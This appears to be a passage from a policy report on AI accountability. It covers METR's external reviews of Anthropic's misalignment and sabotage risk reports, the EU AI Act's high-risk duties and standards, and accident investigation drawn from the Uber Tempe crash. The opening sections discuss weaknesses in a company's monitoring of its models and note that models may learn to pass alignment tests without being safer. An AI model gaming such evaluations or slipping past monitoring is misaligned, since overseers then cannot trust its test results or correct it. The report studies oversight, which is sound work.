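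Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion is much weaker than the shared rating of "low" suggests, because reassurance based on a model's limits no longer applies when the company builds a more capable one.

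The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards. This finding is the clearest benefit of the review, since no outsider could have reached it from published material.

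### What a voluntary audit can establish

A reviewer who sees only a document can still find errors in it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models would automate research and development, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

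But a document review can't reliably find what the company has missed or left out. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. A reviewer who read an earlier report would have had little chance of finding it, but one who could test the classifiers might have.

METR's access has varied with each agreement. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the Claude Mythos 5.1 model without pay, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

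Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, aiming to let evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

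It soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers were less able to check them.

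Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of its methods would help competitors. Financial auditors also see confidential records that investors don't, but investors can rely on an auditor's opinion partly because auditors follow known rules and can be sued for ignoring them. METR's readers have to rely much more on its reputation.

The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

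METR's findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A compliant reviewer would have been unlikely to publish that second conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR cannot make the company change or withdraw a model.

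Even with more authority, auditors would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standard claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests without making them safer. For now, a frontier audit can show whether a company's argument is sound and supported by the evidence, but it can't certify that a model is safe the way an accountant certifies a balance sheet.

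### What the law requires of frontier developers

New York City requires an outside audit of software that ranks job applications, but the best-known laws on frontier AI do not require one for models that their own developers say could cause a catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York State's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

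The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to examine them. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The Act separately requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is based on the company's own commitments and on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

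A compulsory audit of frontier AI could avoid the worst flaw in New York City's law, which is that a company can exempt itself by redescribing how it makes decisions. California's act identifies large frontier developers by their revenue and the computing power they use for training, which a regulator can check. Even before experts agree on a pass mark, legislators could require companies to give auditors access and publish the findings. They could also let a regulator choose the auditor, prohibit the company from vetoing the findings, and give the regulator the unredacted report. The regulator could then act on the evidence, and competitors would learn no more than they do now.

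## The EU AI Act and safety through harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of software, from water supplies to welfare benefits, whereas New York City's audit law covers only one. The EU regulates these uses much as it regulates toys and lifts. The law states what a safe product must achieve, standards bodies write the technical detail, and the maker declares that its product complies. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of those duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards weren't ready, and in July the EU postponed the duties.

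### What counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as software that diagnoses disease from scans. This applies only if the product requires a safety assessment by an outside body.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include public benefits and ambulance dispatch, so the list covers software with decision authority as well as software that controls equipment.

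A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for instance if it only prepares material for a human decision. This resembles the loophole in New York, where employers avoid audits by saying a score is one factor among several. But the European provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and it cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

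Much software with dangerous authority is not AI under the Act. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote, which would exclude the Therac-25's code and MCAS. It is debatable whether a simple formula with weights estimated from past records, such as the American kidney survival score, would count as AI.

### The duties, and a water company's controller

The main requirements for a high-risk system are in Articles 9 to 15:

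| Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data | Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Records | Write technical documentation and make the system log events automatically |
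| Transparency | Give users instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it and step in |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and make the system withstand faults and attacks |

Suppose a company sells an AI controller that predicts dangerous pressure surges in water mains and slows the pumps before a pipe bursts. Once the duties apply, it would go through these stages:

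1. **Classification.** The provider checks Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The controller exists to prevent danger, so it is high-risk.
2. **Development.** The provider assesses the risks, gathers data from varied networks, and builds in logs and a way to stop the controller. It also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.
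3. **Assessment.** The provider checks its own documentation and procedures, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the controller.
4. **Registration.** The provider registers the controller with national authorities. Most other Annex III systems go into the EU database.
5. **Use.** The water company follows the instructions, assigns trained staff with the authority to intervene, and keeps the logs for at least six months. If it retrains the controller so heavily that it becomes a substantially different system, the water company takes on the provider's duties.
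6. **Monitoring.** The provider collects data on how the controller performs in service and corrects or withdraws it if it no longer complies.
7. **Enforcement.** A national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, order a withdrawal and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The first stage is harder to apply to other software at the same waterworks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity might therefore escape the duties until someone shows that a bad schedule could let contaminated water into the pipes. The Act's original preamble also describes safety components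 of infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure can function without, so software that runs the pumps could fall outside the class, although its failure might do more harm than the surge controller's.

The European Commission has tried to settle such questions with draft guidelines on classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### Article 14 and human oversight

Under Article 14, the provider must give the people who supervise a high-risk system the means to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

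- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

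Australia's ban on overriding its aged care algorithm would be hard to reconcile with the fourth item, which covers the ability to override a system's output. The second item offers limited protection because it asks only for awareness of automation bias. Physicians who had taken a course in evaluating AI critically still did worse when researchers planted errors in its advice. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to measure how many errors supervisors catch, or how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. A standard could fill that gap by specifying a test with realistic errors, full-length shifts and the kind of staff who will do the work.

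The water controller acts within seconds, so nobody can review each decision, and the supervisor's main power is to stop it. But stopping the pumps could leave a hospital or a fire crew without water, and leaving them running could burst the main. The provider therefore has to decide in advance what a safe state is, perhaps a reduced flow under simple conventional controls, and the water company has to check that this suits its network.

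### Article 73 and serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
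| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause before telling the authorities. A user who discovers a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authorities. A similar rule for users would not have given regulators a second source on Cruise, because Cruise both developed and operated its cars.

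The definition leaves out near misses. If the controller wrongly shuts down the pumps and an engineer restarts them before anyone is harmed, Article 73 doesn't require a report, even if the event reveals a fault that could later kill someone. A long water outage might not count as "irreversible" disruption either. The provider's monitoring should pick up such events, but the provider doesn't have to report each one to the authorities.

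The EU didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't start until December 2027, so Article 73 has little practical effect before then.

### How a standard creates a presumption

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" don't tell an engineer when to stop testing. Since 1985, the EU has dealt with this by keeping product laws general and leaving the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

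1. The Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard that supports a particular law.
2. The body's technical committee drafts it. For the AI Act, this is a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the request and the law's requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it has complied with the law.

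The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* specifies that the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance without the standard, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its own methods are good enough. Most companies will probably find the standard cheaper and safer, which gives a voluntary document much of the force of law. Authorities can still act against a system that follows every standard but turns out to be dangerous.

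### Who needs an outside assessor

An outside assessor, called a notified body, is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
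| Everything else in Annex III, including power, water, hiring and benefits | The provider |
| Regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the law for that sector requires; the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

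Without a harmonised standard, the maker of a face recognition system must therefore hire an outside assessor, while the maker of the water controller still assesses itself, with less guidance. A water company can switch the controller on without a regulator's approval, which the 737 MAX needed before it entered service.

The case for self-assessment is mainly practical. Notified bodies have little experience with AI and are too few to examine every hiring program in Europe. But there are far fewer infrastructure controllers than hiring programs, and a controller's failure can endanger a whole town. The EU could require outside assessment for controllers without overwhelming the assessors, and starting there would make more sense than treating both kinds of system alike.

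### One standard, three years after the request

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC have since finished one of the standards that the Commission requested. EN 18286, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

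The standard now gives the maker of the water controller an approved method for organising its work, but the maker has no cited standard for how accurate the controller should be, how to test its data or how to design human oversight. Following a process standard is also only weak evidence that the product is safe. CEN-CENELEC overstated the standard's effect when it wrote that it "changes everything".

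Several things slowed the committee down. The Commission made its request before lawmakers had agreed on the final Act, then revised the request in June 2025. Existing international standards for AI were only partly suitable, because they mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. The committee also works by consensus, which takes longer when members disagree about values as well as engineering. To save time, CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to let some drafts skip a final vote.

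### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, including the AI Act. It wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards or other guidance became available, with a final deadline in case they never did. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III.

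| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The package also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct control. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It can also lift AI duties that overlap with another product law if that law already protects people equally well. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Guidance due in September 2027 will replace a planned compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after release.

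Although the package loosened some rules, it also banned AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. National Law Review warned companies not to treat the package as a broad pause.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that both the standards and the national authorities were late, so keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for tasks such as credit scoring, welcomed the delay. The argument for delay has some force, because a company that has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means may spend heavily on the wrong tests, and authorities in different countries may judge the same product differently.

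Other critics of the Act wanted deeper cuts. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If those demands are too heavy, better standards will clarify them but won't necessarily reduce them.

Civil society groups opposed the package because it weakened protections that lawmakers had only recently agreed. People will be subject to Annex III systems without the promised safeguards for another 16 months, and for much longer with some products. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider sells one water controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final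 deadline, 2 August 2030.

The EU also had an alternative to waiting, because the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. These create the same presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would use this power to replace deficient standards. Writing specifications would also have taken time and expertise, but the Commission could have started with a few dangerous uses, such as those in electricity and water supply. A short delay was reasonable because little guidance existed, but exempting existing designs indefinitely is much harder to defend, since their makers will eventually have the standards.

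Fixed dates are better than the Commission's original proposal, under which companies with experts on the committee could have gained time by prolonging its work. These companies still have some incentive to prolong it, because the EU has now shown that it will move a deadline when standards are late.

### Private committees and questions of rights

Harmonised standards for toys mostly concern matters such as sharp edges and toxic paint, whereas those for AI also involve fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting these rights. For example, a standard on data might specify how much less accurate a benefits system may be for a small minority than for everyone else. Statisticians can measure this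 gap, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap is fair.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The group had earlier asked the Commission for the affiliations, but the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. Without them, the charge of dominance is hard to prove or refute, which is a strong argument for disclosure.

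Large companies have knowledge that the committee needs, and they can afford to send staff to meetings for years, which a disability charity usually can't. The Commission told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on how they involved small companies and civil society. Seven Commission officials were observing the committee, without a vote, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and national governments or the European Parliament can object to one after citation.

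These checks work better against a standard that contradicts the Act than against a lenient one. The Commission said it may not interfere in technical content as long as a standard follows EU law and meets the legal requirements, and a weak threshold could pass as technical content. Rejecting a standard would also cause further delay, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept it.

*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The finding doesn't show that the committee is balanced.

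### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards. DIN (2026), the German standards organisation, sells a draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a small expense for a manufacturer, but a provider may need a dozen standards, and someone trying to find out whether a system treated them lawfully might have to buy several.

The EU's Court of Justice weakened this arrangement on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it had refused in order to protect copyright. The Court had already held in James Elliott Construction in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It now ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the four standards, because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

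The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to publish them free of charge. Its ruling also concerned finished standards, while the public has most influence over drafts. Anjinho (2026), the Ombudsman, therefore asked the Commission in April to discuss whether it could legally require more transparency during drafting. The standards bodies can fairly reply that someone has to pay for their work. The EU could reasonably pay for standards that support rules on fundamental rights, since it requested them.

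### Acceptable to whom?

Making the standards free and open would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires that the risk left after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold and names no outside body to make that judgment.

Suppose each water controller fails dangerously once in a million hours, the limit for SIL 2 in the older safety standard IEC 61508. A single water company would expect one such failure in about 114 years and might reasonably accept that. If 5,000 controllers are running across Europe, the total is:

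5,000 × 8,760 hours a year ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 44 dangerous failures a year

Whether 44 is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and how many burst mains the controllers prevent. It also depends on who bears the risk, because the people who would lose their water did not choose the controller. A committee that sets a limit decides for them what risk is acceptable. If it sets no limit, each provider decides for its own product and has a commercial interest in the answer.

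Risks to rights are harder to measure than risks to safety because they have no agreed unit. An engineer can add up injuries, but there is no accepted way to weigh a wrongly refused benefit against faster decisions for everyone else. Medical device makers already set their own criteria for acceptable risk under an international standard. Notified bodies review those criteria for the more dangerous devices, but most providers of the AI systems listed in Annex III have no such reviewer.

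A standard can still make the judgement easier to challenge. It could require the provider to state the expected number of failures across all installations, identify who they would affect, and publish the limit it chose and the reasons for it. Elected officials could then set the limits for the most dangerous uses, as they already do for pollutants in drinking water, and leave the committee to specify how to measure compliance.

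## The proposal for an accident board for algorithms

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system investigates serious incidents involving its own product. In 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist who later co-wrote the plan for independent AI audits, proposed that outsiders investigate such incidents, as they do after a plane crash.

In a lecture the next year, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), he compared three forms of oversight for major algorithms to existing institutions. The first is a review of the developer's plans, like a zoning board's review of house plans. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he added that an inspector also checks the finished house before anyone moves in. The second is continuous monitoring, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The third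 is analysis after a failure, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

Shneiderman wanted a National Algorithms Safety Board. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* describes it as an independent body that would review how programs work, investigate their failures and inform the public. This is a broader job than the NTSB's, and combining these roles is risky because a board that had approved a system's plans would have to investigate whether its own approval was a mistake if the system failed.

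He left open how independent the board should be and whether it could demand evidence or enforce its recommendations. In a later essay, which Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarises, he asked whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could do some of the work.

### How the transportation board works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent with a 1974 law. The board does not write safety rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the agencies that do. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

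The NTSB can subpoena records and take possession of wreckage. It also invites manufacturers, operators, unions and regulators to join an investigation as "parties". They supply engineers who understand the equipment and help establish the facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. The board's own staff write the analysis, although parties can submit their own conclusions. Taking part gives companies some influence over an inquiry into their own conduct, but the board can expel a party that breaks the rules. It removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018 after the company published information about a fatal crash.

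The board looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. Its regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and American law does not allow its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Engineers therefore have less to fear from speaking openly, though police and litigants can still gather their own evidence.

After an investigation, the board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't compel anyone to make them. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in 2025, the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board rejected the agency's responses to 11 of them.

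### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The table is based on the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

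| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
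| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too close to steer around; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alarm sounded as the software began a gentle slowdown |
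| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalking pedestrians, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

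Uber's design defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than a set limit. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop without exceeding those limits. Uber's car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction then would have left plenty of room to stop.

When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. The software was then designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

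A rough calculation shows what the delay may have cost. When it began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching that point would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 18 mph

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking would have delayed it by about 0.4 seconds. Police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second. The 0.4-second estimate assumes that the brakes reached full force at once, which Uber's limit on abrupt braking would have prevented.

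The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the company that made the system, so it probably shows the best case.

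The operator could have prevented the crash too. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet and her own phone was in her purse. But the tablet's records showed she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme.

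### From the operator to the company and the state

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Uber relied on her attention and should have expected it to lapse.

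Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which made an operator's lapse more dangerous. A camera faced the remaining operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The company also had no formal safety management system. The NTSB listed these weaknesses as contributing causes and traced them to an inadequate safety culture.

Investigators also listed insufficient oversight by Arizona as a contributing cause, because the state had let Uber test without first reviewing its safety plans. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber criminally. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

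The board made six recommendations, with mixed results:

- **Uber** was to finish introducing a safety management system. It had already restored the second operator, begun monitoring operators in real time, and changed the software to keep an object's path history and brake to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber sold its self-driving division about a year after the board's report.
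- **NHTSA**, the federal road safety regulator, was to make companies submit safety self-assessments and then evaluate them. NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in 86. But the agency kept the assessments voluntary, and in January 2025 it was still proposing a voluntary programme for automated vehicles.
- **Arizona** was to require applications and have experts review them before allowing tests. The two recommendations to the state did not produce such a review. A 2021 law instead relies largely on companies to certify that their driverless cars meet its requirements.
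- **The association of state motor vehicle administrators** was to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to review applications.

After its car killed someone, Uber changed much more than the governments that could have imposed rules on every company. But the investigation gave the public an account of the crash that did not depend on Uber's. After the Cruise crash five years later, the most detailed accounts came from firms that Cruise had hired.

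### What a technical account would miss

The software lost Herzberg's path history and then delayed braking. Uber fixed both faults. An engineer could explain the crash by citing them, but that wouldn't explain why Uber was testing software with those faults on public roads at night.

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational safety at the University of Nottingham, looked for the wider causes in 48 public documents about the crash. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, sorts them into five sources of risk:

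| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How a failure in one part affects others | Misclassifying Herzberg prevented a correct prediction, which prevented early braking |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | Nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of test operations |
| Technological | What the equipment can and can't do | The software discarded path histories |
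| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know or learn | Operators regularly met jaywalkers, but Uber did not prepare the software for them |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and pressures | Staff could not halt testing when they thought the cars were unsafe |

These causes reinforced one another. Managers wanted more autonomous miles, a figure the press followed closely, and using one operator per car let the same staff cover more miles. Uber reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017 it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers removed the emergency braking that passengers would have found uncomfortable. The cars were also having more safety incidents than staff could review. After one car drove on the pavement, several days reportedly passed before anyone examined the incident.

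This part of Macrae's evidence comes largely from journalists who interviewed current and former employees and obtained internal documents. He notes that the NTSB had not explored this background, so even a respected accident board can miss commercial pressures. His framework is a good checklist for investigators, but it can't show how much each cause contributed. He studied a single company after a death, and other developers may have worked under similar pressure without causing a death.

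### Would the model work for algorithms?

An accident board that waited for disasters would miss many software failures, because they don't produce an obvious event like a plane crash. The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm missed two-thirds of cases in the Michigan test, but no single death would have looked like a software accident, because people also die of sepsis when the alarm works. Similarly, if an algorithm gives older Australians too little care, the harm shows up only in statistics.

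This is a reason for the board to also examine random samples of a system's decisions, much as the NTSB already studies safety problems across many accidents. The board would still have to choose which cases to investigate. The NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes, and it chose the one in Tempe, Arizona, because it raised questions that mattered far beyond that crash.

Companies may object that the evidence is proprietary. This problem seems manageable, since Uber gave the Tempe investigators extensive data and the board published its findings without publishing the source code. The investigators depended partly on Uber's help, because it also supplied the playback of its sensor recordings, but they could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. An AI model running in a company's data centre usually has no second recorder, and the company may replace the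 model before investigators arrive. A board for algorithms would therefore need the power to make companies preserve the model, its settings and its logs.

Speed is a harder problem. The NTSB adopted its final report 20 months after Herzberg's death. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, but an AI company may release several new models in 20 months. Publishing early findings and urgent recommendations would help. Lessons about supervision and management would also last longer than those about a particular model.

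Defenders of the existing agencies point out that those agencies know their sectors. Someone investigating a sepsis alarm needs to understand hospitals at least as well as software. But an agency that has approved or neglected a product has a reason to avoid blaming itself. Arizona, for example, would have found it awkward to identify its own oversight as a cause of Herzberg's death. Separate investigators for each sector would combine expertise with independence. England already has a Health Services Safety Investigations Body. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026) set out that body's reaction to proposals for regulating medical AI in September 2026. A small central board could lend software specialists to such bodies and investigate systems that have no sector investigator, such as welfare algorithms and general-purpose AI.

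The board's lack of enforcement power is easier to defend. If the board could impose its recommendations, it would become a regulator and would eventually have to investigate failures of its own rules. A reasonable compromise is to require agencies to respond publicly to the recommendations and explain any refusal. Legislators would then have a list of known dangers that nobody has dealt with, though they might not act on it either.

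### The cyber board that lasted three years

The United States has already tried an accident board for software, although only for security breaches. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which The Washington Times describes as modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. It began work in 2022 with members from government and industry.

The board published three reviews. The last, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The NTSB had made a similar finding about Uber. The Microsoft review shows that such a board can look beyond a technical fault and criticise a powerful company.

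The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not subpoena evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Some members worked for technology companies that competed with those under review or sold them services. Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a software update, but the board never published a review of that attack.

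In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and never finished. A president had created the board by executive order, so the next administration could close it without asking Congress.

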